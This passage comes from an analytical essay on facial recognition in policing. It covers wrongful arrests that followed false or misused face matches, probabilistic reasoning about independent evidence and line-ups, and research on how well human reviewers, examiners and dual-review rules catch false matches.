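Meredith asked whether anything in the complaint tied Osorio to the crime apart from the match. A detective can ask the same question, called the removal test, before applying for a warrant. She lists everything that points to the suspect. The independent evidence is what remains after she crosses out the match and anything it could have influenced, such as a colleague's opinion, formed after seeing the result, that the two faces look alike.

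A match may lead police to independent evidence. For example, they might request the matched person's phone records. If those records place the phone at the scene, they count as independent evidence because the phone's location did not depend on the software's result.

A sensible rule would require substantial evidence independent of the match but would let police add the match to it. Requiring that evidence to justify the arrest by itself would waste much of what the match contributes. For example, each person returned by the search of 10 million images has a 1/11 chance of being the culprit. Suppose that the culprit's phone was certainly near the scene, and that an innocent candidate's phone would have been there 1% of the time. Finding a candidate's phone there multiplies the odds by 100, from 1:10 to 10:1, and raises the probability to about 91%. Without the match, the same phone record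 would raise an arbitrary person's chance from one in 10 million to about one in 100,000. The match and the record can therefore justify an arrest together when neither could alone.

The arrest of Jalil Richardson fell far short of this standard. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes the case. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park, learned that it was stolen and reported it. Investigators ran the suspect's image through facial recognition software, which flagged Richardson as an "85 percent" match. That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that he was the seller. Richardson lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville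 before prosecutors dropped the charges. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The only other investigative step Reason identifies is a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson's picture was in that line-up because of the match, so a detective applying the test would cross out the line-up too, leaving nothing to connect Richardson to the car. The time cards were evidence that somebody else had sold it.

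Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, lost even more time over a series of bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo's police have no facial recognition software of their own. According to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, an investigator in the neighbouring West Fargo department ran the search, which returned a social media photograph of Lipps. Detective Lucas Heck in Fargo received the result and asked for a warrant. Federal marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025.

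According to the fuller chronology in Wendela, the arrested woman spent nearly four months in Tennessee awaiting extradition, then about two in North Dakota, before her release on Christmas Eve. Her lawyer had produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* gives the impression that she spent six months in a North Dakota jail.

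The parties dispute what evidence against Lipps would remain without the match. Lipps says in her lawsuit that no bank witness had identified her and that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage. If she is right, there would be no other evidence. Fargo and Heck reply that investigators used the match alongside other methods, and they deny that Heck did no further investigation. To settle this, the court will have to find out what those methods were and whether any of them pointed to Lipps for a reason other than her face.

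### When the face is right and the suspect is wrong

According to Lipps's complaint, the photograph was connected with a fake identity card that the thief had used, and nobody had confirmed that it showed the thief. A case against someone found by a face search needs evidence that the person in the image committed the act and that the suspect is that person. A match bears only on the second point.

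A correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the case of a supermarket manager it calls Nick. An undercover officer in Jacksonville was posing online as a 13-year-old girl, and a man who tried to entice her sent photographs of Nick taken from the internet. The software correctly matched the photographs to Nick, and deputies arrested him at work. A court ordered him to live apart from his two young children, and the case cost his family $45,000 before prosecutors dropped it.

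More accurate software would not have helped Nick. The removal test would have, if the detective had treated sending the messages as the act in question, because nothing but the match linked Nick to them. Records of who had opened the account, and from where, might have shown whether he sent them. The Florida Trib found that the deputies skipped basic investigative work that would have led them to the real sender.

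In a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, police had only weak evidence that the man in the image they searched was the killer. Their footage of the shooting did not show the killer's face. Six days later, officers watching street cameras saw a man elsewhere with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, a search with that second recording returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Even a perfect match could show only that Tolbert was the man in the later recording, and the link to the killing still depended on his clothes, build and walk.

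Officers obtained a warrant, searched his home and found a gun. If tests tied the gun to the shooting, it would be strong independent evidence against him, but it could not justify the search that produced it. Police must apply the removal test to what they know before an arrest or search. The trial judge, Richard McMonagle, compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause alone, and threw out the evidence. Prosecutors appealed, and the case was before an appeals court in April 2026, when the defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) filed a brief, so McMonagle's ruling is not settled law. The comparison is still good, because detectives know they can act on a tip once they have confirmed enough of it.

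### Why a line-up after a match is weak evidence

In a typical American photo line-up, a witness looks at six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, that supports the match less than it seems to, even though the witness saw the culprit. The software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit's face will tend to pick him for the same reason.

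The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this objection in its lawsuit for Robert Dillon. According to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, police arrested him with only a match and a line-up pick as evidence. The ACLU adds that police choose fillers, the other people in the line-up, who look like the suspect, when they should choose people who look like the culprit. An innocent suspect may then be the person in the line-up who most resembles the culprit.

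A likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. It is the chance that the witness picks the suspect if he is guilty, divided by the chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent. Suppose that a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect by some route unrelated to his face, he is no likelier to attract the witness than anyone else in the line-up, and a witness who always picks someone will choose him one time in six. The likelihood ratio is

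0.70 / (1/6) = 4.2.

If the software chose him as a lookalike, the witness might pick him half the time, which gives

0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4.

The last column of the table starts each suspect with a 1/11 chance of guilt before the line-up.

| Type of suspect | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found without using his face | 70% | 1 in 6 | 4.2 | 30% |
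| Found by a face search | 70% | 1 in 2 | 1.4 | 12% |

The witness's pick raises the probability that the second suspect is the culprit from 9% to 12%. American courts avoid attaching a percentage to probable cause, but a one-in-eight chance would be a poor reason to jail someone. The rates are illustrative, and real witnesses sometimes pick nobody. If they picked nobody half the time when the culprit was absent, both ratios would double, but the lookalike's would still be a third of the other.

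A second witness adds little to the case against a lookalike. Two picks of him give a ratio of 1.4 × 1.4, or just under 2, which raises his chance of guilt to only 16%. The ratio would be 4.2 × 4.2, or about 17.6, for a suspect found without using his face. Even that 16% assumes that the witnesses choose independently, and the two people who saw Richardson's picture were brothers who may well have discussed the man who sold the car.

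Police could improve the line-up by choosing fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. An innocent suspect's chance of being picked would then fall back towards one in six, but a guilty suspect would also be harder to pick out. If witnesses picked a guilty suspect only 50% of the time, he would be three times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, rather than 1.4 times. That would raise a 1 in 11 chance that the suspect is the culprit to only 23%, so police would still need other evidence.

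A witness who has studied an innocent man's photograph in a line-up may later remember his face as the culprit's and sincerely identify him in court. The case then appears to have a match, a line-up pick and an eyewitness, although all three come from the same resemblance.

### What the judge needs to know

A judge can apply the removal test only if the police disclose the match. Kilmer's complaint mentioned only investigative tools. In Cleveland, the detectives' affidavit left out the face search, the other people it returned and a disclaimer from the software's maker, Clearview AI, that its reports are not admissible in court. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police reports can refer to a software search only as reviewing footage and making further inquiries. By the time the defence sees the file, the case may rest on evidence the police found later, with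 nothing to show how they first arrived at the suspect.

An affidavit should say at least that police ran a face search, what image they used, how many people it returned and where the suspect ranked among them. It should also list the evidence that does not depend on the match, and any evidence that points away from the suspect. A detective could do this in half an hour or less if someone kept the records. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet would require police to record every facial recognition examination and keep the records under the rules on evidence that favours a defendant. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

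Non-disclosure also makes it difficult to say how often matches lead to wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* describes the arrest of Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma as the fourteenth known case in the United States. Police arrested her on a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited. Reason, citing the ACLU, reports at least 15 cases since 2019. These counts include only people who found out about the search, and there could be many more who did not. There is also no comparable count of arrests in which the software was right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures.

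Detroit has changed its practice, which Insurance Journal attributes to Woodruff's arrest and another case. The other case was presumably that of Robert Williams, with whom the city settled in 2024. Woodruff's arrest came before that settlement, so it doesn't show how well the new rules work. A better measure would be how many of Detroit's arrest warrants are still based on a match and a line-up.

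### "One tool in a large toolbox"

Police forces accused of relying on a match usually say they had other evidence. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told a local television station that facial recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it would be wrong to assume the match decided Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier said of Dillon's case that if anyone offered a match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. Fargo's lawyers and the prosecutors in Cleveland made similar arguments about their own cases.

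Police can truthfully describe a line-up and a detective's own comparison of the photographs as additional tools, but both depend on the resemblance that the software found. If police say that they had other evidence, they should be able to name one item that would still point to the suspect if he looked nothing like the culprit. The reports of Richardson's arrest include no such item.

Requiring such an item may let some culprits escape. A stranger who passes a bad cheque may leave nothing behind except his face on a camera, and he may have moved on by the time police find more. Questioning him first could also warn him. But in the cases described here, a modest inquiry would have avoided the arrest. Osorio's work in Nebraska, Richardson's time cards and Lipps's bank records all existed before the arrests. An employer can often confirm a shift without the employee knowing.

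Urgency is a better reason for a shorter check. When a live facial recognition alert suggests that a passer-by is a man wanted on a warrant, the warrant already provides grounds to arrest that man. The officer only has to establish whether the passer-by is him, which a driving licence, a distinctive tattoo or a fingerprint may settle within minutes. In Western Australia, officers questioned someone after each of the nine wrong alerts and arrested no one.

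Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the same television station that the technology is "simply too dangerous for law enforcement to be using at all". The arrests in Jacksonville partly support his view, because the sheriff there had stated the right rule and it did not protect Richardson. But a ban would mean losing the cases where a match leads police to sound evidence against the right person, and nobody has counted those. Before choosing a ban, a legislature could make the rule enforceable by requiring judges to refuse any warrant application that cites no independent evidence.

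## How well people catch a wrong match

Rules that require human review of a match rely on the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. Detective Kilmer compared the images in Alain Osorio's case himself and missed the error. One case is weak evidence, but psychologists have also tested how well passport officers, forensic examiners, students and members of the public notice wrong matches.

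In most of these experiments, people caught the majority of the wrong matches, but the share they missed ranged from under a tenth to more than half. They also rejected many correct matches. The results depended on who was looking, how alike the faces were and whether the person already knew the machine's answer.

### Why strangers are hard to compare

Nearly everyone can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but matching strangers' faces is much harder. *Face matching in a long task* suggests that comparing unfamiliar faces depends on the particular images, and a change of lighting, expression or angle can greatly change how a face looks. Someone who knows a woman well has seen her tired, sunburnt and laughing, and has learned what stays the same. A border officer with one old passport photograph has to guess whether a narrower jaw comes from age, the camera or a different person. Even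 with sharp, front-facing photographs taken on the same day, people get 10% to 20% of pairs wrong, according to *Matching Faces Against the Clock*.

Good software makes the reviewer's job harder because it rejects the easy pairs. Two strangers usually differ in ways that anyone can see, and the software filters out such pairs, so the false matches that remain are pairs of people who look alike. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, each is roughly the most similar pair in a million. A larger database also contains more lookalikes. Researchers who want a difficult test now use software to choose the non-matching faces, as in *Selecting police super-recognisers*.

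A reviewer may notice a scar or a tattoo that the software ignores, but people and software also make some of the same errors, which makes the reviewer a weaker safeguard. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people's accuracy on a pair of faces was correlated with the similarity score from a real algorithm. The people checking the software were therefore also likely to misjudge the pairs it was most likely to get wrong.

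### Passport officers at their desks

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students approached them with numbered cards. When an officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photograph of either that student or someone who looked like the student. The officer had ten seconds to accept or reject the photograph as a match. The students could not see the screen, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

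The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The test was easier than real work because the valid photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from a diverse group of 17 students of the same sex. A real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles him more closely.

Two further tests compared the officers with other people. In one, 27 officers and 38 students compared a new photograph with either a two-year-old one or a picture from current official ID. The two groups did about equally well overall, although the officers took much longer over each pair. In the other, a standard face-matching test, officers got 79.2% right, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Years of service made no measurable difference in any of the tests. The researchers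 suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. Accuracy varied greatly between individual officers, and some made no errors.

### Picking from a candidate list

A candidate list is harder because the software has searched for lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built lists with the software the Australian Passport Office used to detect people applying under a second name. For each applicant's photograph, the software searched more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar strangers. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to choose the applicant or answer that the applicant was absent.

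The 24 passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their jobs were right 48.1% of the time. Forty-eight untrained people scored 47.6%, and seven specialist examiners, who make detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. Since the applicant was absent from half of the lists, anyone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, without catching any fraud. The staff did better than random guessing, which would be right only 11% of the time with nine possible answers. But they made so many errors that the software's benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole system.

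The examiners' advantage came from choosing the wrong person less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as anyone else to answer that he was absent. Avoiding wrong choices is the more useful skill for protecting an innocent person on a police candidate list. With seven examiners, the size of the advantage is uncertain, and the study can't show whether it came from training, practice or natural ability. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* later reported that seven super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on the same kind of test.

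The software in the 2015 study is old. A modern system would be more likely to list the right person if the database held his photograph. It might also list strangers who look more like him, so checking the list has not necessarily become easier.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and the algorithms of 2017

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of specialists. The researchers chose pairs of photographs that had proved difficult for both people and software, and asked participants to rate each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant rates a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair, counting ties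 as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group | Participants | Median accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

All three groups of face specialists did better than the fingerprint examiners and the students, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. The students took the test in one session, while everyone else had three months, so the students may have scored lower partly because of time or motivation. Job title is a poor guide to one person's ability. Each specialist group had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had someone who made no errors.

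The researchers gave the same pairs to four algorithms. One from 2015 scored 0.68, the same as the median student, one from 2016 scored 0.76, and two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96. The best algorithm scored slightly above the median examiner. These results are out of date and are not evidence that software and the best people are now about equal. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, a more recent algorithm got all 160 pairs right, while people in a pilot test averaged 64%.

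Examiners are the best-qualified people to review matches, but they work slowly, and a police force scanning a crowd cannot wait days for an opinion on a passer-by. The person checking an alert on the street is more likely to be about as skilled as the review staff in Sydney than as an examiner.

### Stricter settings leave harder errors

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often people catch the errors of current commercial software at the thresholds organisations use, which none of the studies above had done. The study used 801 volunteers and four commercial algorithms, and the US Department of Homeland Security paid for it.

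The researchers began with passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and found, for each algorithm, the thresholds that produced one false match per 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million comparisons. They sorted pairs of strangers into three bands by score: lower (between the first and second thresholds), medium (between the second and third) and higher (between the third and fourth). They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, excluding twins, and added three same-person pairs that scored just above the strictest threshold, making twelve pairs for each algorithm.

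Each volunteer saw the twelve pairs from one algorithm and rated them on a seven-point scale, with no time limit and no training in face comparison. The researchers did not tell them what the algorithm had decided. An answer of "not sure" counted as "different people", which raises the volunteers' score for catching false matches.

The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lower band and 21% of those in the higher band, so detection fell from 91.5% to 79%. The share of false matches they accepted more than doubled. The paper says at one point that detection "dropped by more than half", which does not fit its own figures.

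The paper reports two measures from which the rate for each algorithm can be calculated. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well reviewers told the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, c, measures how inclined they were to answer "different". If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

share of false matches accepted = Φ(−c − d′/2).

For algorithm C in the higher band, d′ was 1.06 and c was 0.02, so reviewers accepted Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.55), or 29%, of the wrong matches. The other percentages for single algorithms come from the same formula.

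| Algorithm | Lower band | Medium band | Higher band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

All four algorithms missed about 1% of genuine matches or fewer at every setting, so a buyer comparing these error rates would have thought them nearly equal. In the higher band, however, reviewers accepted far more of C's false matches than of A's or D's. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that organisations consider this when they choose software. That is sensible, but each percentage for a single algorithm is based on only three pairs of faces. Because two hundred people judged each pair, the percentage is a good estimate for those three pairs, but it is a poor one for the other pairs the algorithm might confuse. Testing three different pairs could change the order of the algorithms. The overall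 decline from the lower band to the higher is more reliable because it appeared with all four.

Organisations should not loosen their thresholds to give reviewers easier errors to catch. Reviewers catch a smaller share of false matches at a strict threshold, but far fewer get past them. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of strangers. With a threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons, it produces 1,000 false matches, about 900 of them in the lower band, 90 in the medium band, 9 in the higher band and one beyond it. At the rates in the last row of the table, reviewers would accept about 88. With a threshold that allows one per 100,000, the software produces ten false matches and reviewers accept two or three.

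Reviewers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. The pairs were difficult, and three quarters of those each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different". The rejection rate still limits how much a reviewer's confirmation adds. In the search of ten million images described earlier, each person returned had a 1 in 11 chance of being the right one. A reviewer who accepts 67% of genuine matches and 21% of false ones is 3.2 times as likely to confirm the right person as a wrong one. Her confirmation would raise the chance from 9% to about 24%, which is far too low to justify an arrest. Even 24% is probably too high, because the false matches in that search would have scored above the strictest threshold in the study, where the researchers expect people to do worse still.

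Worse photographs would probably change the results too. Everyone in the study had posed for a good camera in even light, but detectives often have to work from a security-camera still.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

In real work, the reviewer usually knows what the software decided. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, measured its effect in three experiments modelled on the work of staff who supervise electronic passport gates. In each experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, 15 of which showed different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The researchers assigned the labels themselves, making 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

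In the first experiment, the researchers told participants to ignore the labels. In the second, they warned participants that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully, which is close to what operators are asked to do under face matching policies. The table gives the share of different-person pairs that participants identified correctly.

| Instruction | Label "different" | Label "unresolved" | Label "same" |
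|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully | 70% | 69% | 48% |

When participants were checking, a correct label barely helped them with these pairs, but a wrong one reduced their success from 69% to 48%. At that rate, they would have let through more than half of the impostors the machine had already accepted. Even participants trying to ignore the labels did worse across all the pairs when a label was wrong than when it was right.

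The third experiment was designed to build participants' trust in the computer. Participants saw no wrong labels in the first two thirds of the test, and in the first third the computer told them after each answer whether they had been right. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. An operator whose software is nearly always correct is in a similar position. The exact figure deserves little weight because each participant saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label, which gave 30 such answers in total.

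The participants were students, and a passport officer with a career at stake might be more careful. But the officer may have to supervise up to seven gates at once, and she would have more reason to trust her software because it would be wrong much less often than one time in five.

People also make the opposite mistake of overruling the software when it is right. In the experiments by Carragher and Hancock that Mueller and colleagues describe, most participants were more accurate with help from an algorithm that was right more than 90% of the time. But they did far worse than the algorithm alone because they overruled many of its correct answers, even though the researchers had told them exactly how accurate it was. So a reviewer who often disagrees with the software is a good reviewer only if her disagreements fall on the wrong matches.

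Mueller and colleagues ran experiments using an algorithm's real output. Participants in London judged each pair of faces unaided, then saw the algorithm's result and judged the pair again. One group saw the similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but the second leaned more towards "match" and was overconfident about difficult pairs. Australia's Face Verification Service normally returns a "yes" or a "no", so anyone reviewing its answers sees the kind of result that encouraged overconfidence in the experiments. No participant was as accurate as the algorithm, which made no errors.

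One remedy is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. This works in a laboratory, where participants see all kinds of pairs, but less well in an office that reviews only matches, because the reviewer there knows that the software has accepted every pair she sees. To fix this, the office would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected.

### Rare impostors and long shifts

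Most experiments use far more mismatches than a reviewer would see at work. People who seldom encounter a mismatch become worse at noticing one. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

A tenth is still a high proportion of impostors. White and colleagues mention an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If reviewers miss nearly half of the mismatches when they make up a tenth of cases, they may well miss more at one in 400, but measuring this would take enormous experiments. It would be easier to slip known mismatches into reviewers' ordinary work, as suggested earlier for officers at a licensing counter, and this would also make mismatches less rare.

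Fysh and Bindemann report from earlier research that people get considerably worse at spotting different-person pairs over one long session. *Face matching in a long task* states in its full title that "enforced rest and desk-switching cannot maintain identification accuracy". Shorter sessions may therefore work better than long ones with breaks.

Fysh and Bindemann also cite two experiments, *Matching Faces Against the Clock* and *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, as evidence that people make more errors when they have to hurry. But extra time does not prevent every error. The Sydney officers took longer than the students and gained very little from it. In the 2015 study of candidate lists, untrained people with no time limit on each list averaged about 42%, while a different untrained group with 18 seconds per list averaged 47.6%. The groups are not strictly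 comparable, but a shortage of time cannot explain why both did so badly. An employer that gives staff two minutes for each comparison instead of ten seconds removes one cause of error but should expect others to remain.

### Asking a second person

If one reviewer is unreliable, the natural response is to add another, and some organisations, including Britain's Home Office, have rules that call for two people. The value of the second depends on whether the two make different errors. Suppose each accepts 30% of false matches, and the organisation acts only if both confirm. If their errors are independent, both accept

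0.30 × 0.30 = 9%.

If they make exactly the same errors, both accept 30%, and the second reviewer has added nothing except her salary.

Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between, partly because they look at the same faces. For example, if each reviewer accepts 10% of the half of false matches that are fairly easy to catch, and 50% of the other half, which are close lookalikes, each accepts 30% overall. Even if the two reviewers never speak to each other, they both accept 1% of the easy matches and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall.

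People accept even more wrong matches when they know someone else's answer. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, participants who were checking carefully accepted 31% of different-person pairs when the label gave no answer, and 52% when it read "same". The researchers had told them only that someone or something had judged each pair, so a colleague's confirmation might well have a similar effect. The table uses 30% for a reviewer who has seen no answer and 52% for one who has. Its third and fourth rows assume that the reviewers' errors are otherwise independent.

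| Situation | First reviewer accepts | Second reviewer accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Half the pairs easy, half hard | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| Second knows the first confirmed | 30% | 52% | 16% |
| Both know the software reported a match | 52% | 52% | 27% |
| Identical errors | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the fourth row, two people who know the software's answer let through almost as many false matches as one person who does not. The percentages come from a small experiment with students, so they are not forecasts for a police force. They suggest that hiding earlier answers from reviewers may prevent nearly as many false matches as adding a second reviewer.

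Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each match also means that more genuine matches are rejected. If each reviewer rejects a third of genuine matches, as the volunteers did in Edakoth and colleagues' study, and their errors are independent, the pair will reject about 55%. That rate may be acceptable in police work when the software's match is only one lead among several, but it would not be acceptable at a passport gate.

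There is direct evidence that combining separate judgements improves accuracy. Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of participants in the 2018 study who had worked alone. The median accuracy of super-recognisers rose from 0.83 for one person to 0.98 for two, and that of facial reviewers rose from 0.87 to 0.93. With four examiners, the median reached 1.0. Participants must often have made different errors, because averaging identical ratings would have changed nothing. However, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did. Some of that agreement may come from being right, but examiners who use similar methods may also make similar mistakes. An office that wants independent opinions might therefore pair an examiner with a super-recogniser, although nobody seems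 to have tested whether this works better than pairing two examiners.

The number of people who handled a match is, by itself, weak evidence that someone would have caught an error. Officers in two police departments handled the wrong match that led to Angela Lipps's arrest, and she still spent months in jail.

### The European two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing them with a database. This definition would normally cover a search using a face from a security camera, but it excludes a one-to-one check whose only purpose is to confirm a claimed identity.

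Under the article, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification, or base a decision on it, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is the rule in the calculation above under which a false match can do harm only if both reviewers accept it.

The article's two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force is exempt only if such a law exists. But organisations in these fields search for unknown faces most often, so a few broadly written national laws could remove the requirement from most of the cases where a wrong match leads to an arrest. There is a reasonable argument for some exceptions, because an officer alone at a remote border post at night may have nobody to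 ask, and a wanted person will not wait for a second check. A law could allow a brief stop on one officer's judgement but require a second person to confirm the match before an arrest.

"Separately" is also weaker than "independently". According to the Act's introductory recitals, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically. The article does not require the organisation to hide the software's answer from either reviewer, or the first reviewer's answer from the second. Two properly trained officers who each see "match" on the screen and press a button a minute apart would probably satisfy the wording. They could perform like the pair in the fourth row of the table, letting through 27% of wrong matches where an independent pair would let through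 9%.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed the Act's high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for the category that includes remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027. Governments that intend to use the exception have until then to explain why a second opinion would be disproportionate.

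### When a person and a machine do better together

The second opinion could come from software instead. In the 2018 study, averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave a median accuracy of 1.0, significantly better than averaging two examiners' ratings. NIST, the American measurement institute whose scientists worked on the study, announced that trained people "perform best with a computer as a partner, not another person". But averaging an examiner's ratings with the 2015 algorithm's scores brought no improvement, so the benefit evidently depends on the quality of the algorithm.

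*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for when combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's improves accuracy. The researchers reused ratings of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. An algorithm from 2015 had an AUC of 0.947 on the same pairs. The researchers converted its scores to the human rating scale, averaged them with each person's ratings, and tested whether the average was more accurate than the better of the two alone.

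The gain from combining a person's judgments with the algorithm's was largest when the two were about equally accurate, and it shrank steadily as the gap between them grew. On this test, a less accurate person could still improve the result if their AUC was no more than 0.092 below the algorithm's 0.947, which put the limit at 0.855. Most people below that level made the combined result worse than the algorithm's alone. The same rule held for pairs of people, so adding a weak second reviewer to a strong one can make the result worse.

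Averaging two partners' answers cancels errors when one is wrong and the other is right with similar confidence. If one partner is wrong much more often than the other, that partner has more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

When the researchers paired everyone with the algorithm regardless of ability, average accuracy rose to 0.962, but 18 of the 73 pairings (24.66%) did worse than the algorithm alone. When they paired it only with people within the limit and otherwise used the algorithm's answer, the average was 0.969 and no result was worse than the algorithm's. On a second test, from 2018, the algorithm alone scored 0.958. Pairing it with all 184 participants lowered the average to 0.944, while selective pairing raised it to 0.975.

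The algorithms date from 2015 and 2017, so the results are only a limited guide to current practice. If a modern system makes almost no errors on a set of faces, very few people will be close enough to its accuracy to improve its answers. On worse images, the software's advantage may be smaller, and more people could help. The limit also differed between the two tests, so an organisation cannot use 0.092 as a general standard.

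Averaging also differs from most human review. Phillips and colleagues took a person's and a machine's independent judgments of every pair and combined them with a formula. A reviewer at work usually sees only the software's matches, knows its answer, and can only accept or reject it. She can prevent false matches from causing harm, but she can also reject correct ones, and she cannot recover matches that the software missed.

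A reviewer with the error rates of the Sydney passport officers reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 6.5% of the matches are wrong. If ten of 10,000 matches from a one-to-one check were impostors, she would stop about nine of them but reject about 600 honest people. If both kinds of error mattered equally, it would be better to accept the matches without review. In a one-to-many search of a large database, most of the matches may be wrong, and review is useful there.

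Accepting a wrong match and rejecting a correct one seldom matter equally. At a border, sending 600 travellers to a staffed desk may be acceptable if it stops nine impostors. In a police search, a wrongful arrest is much worse than a lost lead, so review is worthwhile even if only a small share of the matches are wrong. The reviewer should be able to stop the case, but her agreement should count for little as evidence against the suspect.

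Selective pairing also requires an organisation to know how accurate each of its reviewers is. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on simulations of their own work. The passport staff in the 2015 study ranged from 20% to 85% correct, and how long they had worked there did not predict their accuracy.

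## What operators must be trained to do

The Sydney passport staff did not get better at comparing faces with years on the job, so an employer who wants accurate reviewers has to train them, recruit people who are already good at it, or both. Policies on face matching usually require training, but that may mean anything from a lesson on logging in to a course on the anatomy of the ear.

An operator needs four skills. The first is submitting a suitable image for a permitted purpose and keeping the result secure. The second is understanding what a score, a "yes" or a "no match" shows. The third is telling whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. The fourth is knowing what else to find out before acting. Someone can have one of these skills and lack the others. Detective Kilmer got a name from the software easily, but he misjudged the two faces and, if Alain Osorio's allegations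 are right, looked for nothing else to connect Osorio with the bank.

### Reading a score or a "no match"

Reading results should be the easiest of these skills to teach. The most common mistake is to treat a match score as the probability that two records belong to the same person. This mistake appears in the official glossary of the Department of Home Affairs' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2019), which defines a match score as a number that quantifies the "assessed probability" that two records match. An officer who learned that definition would take a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of having the right person.

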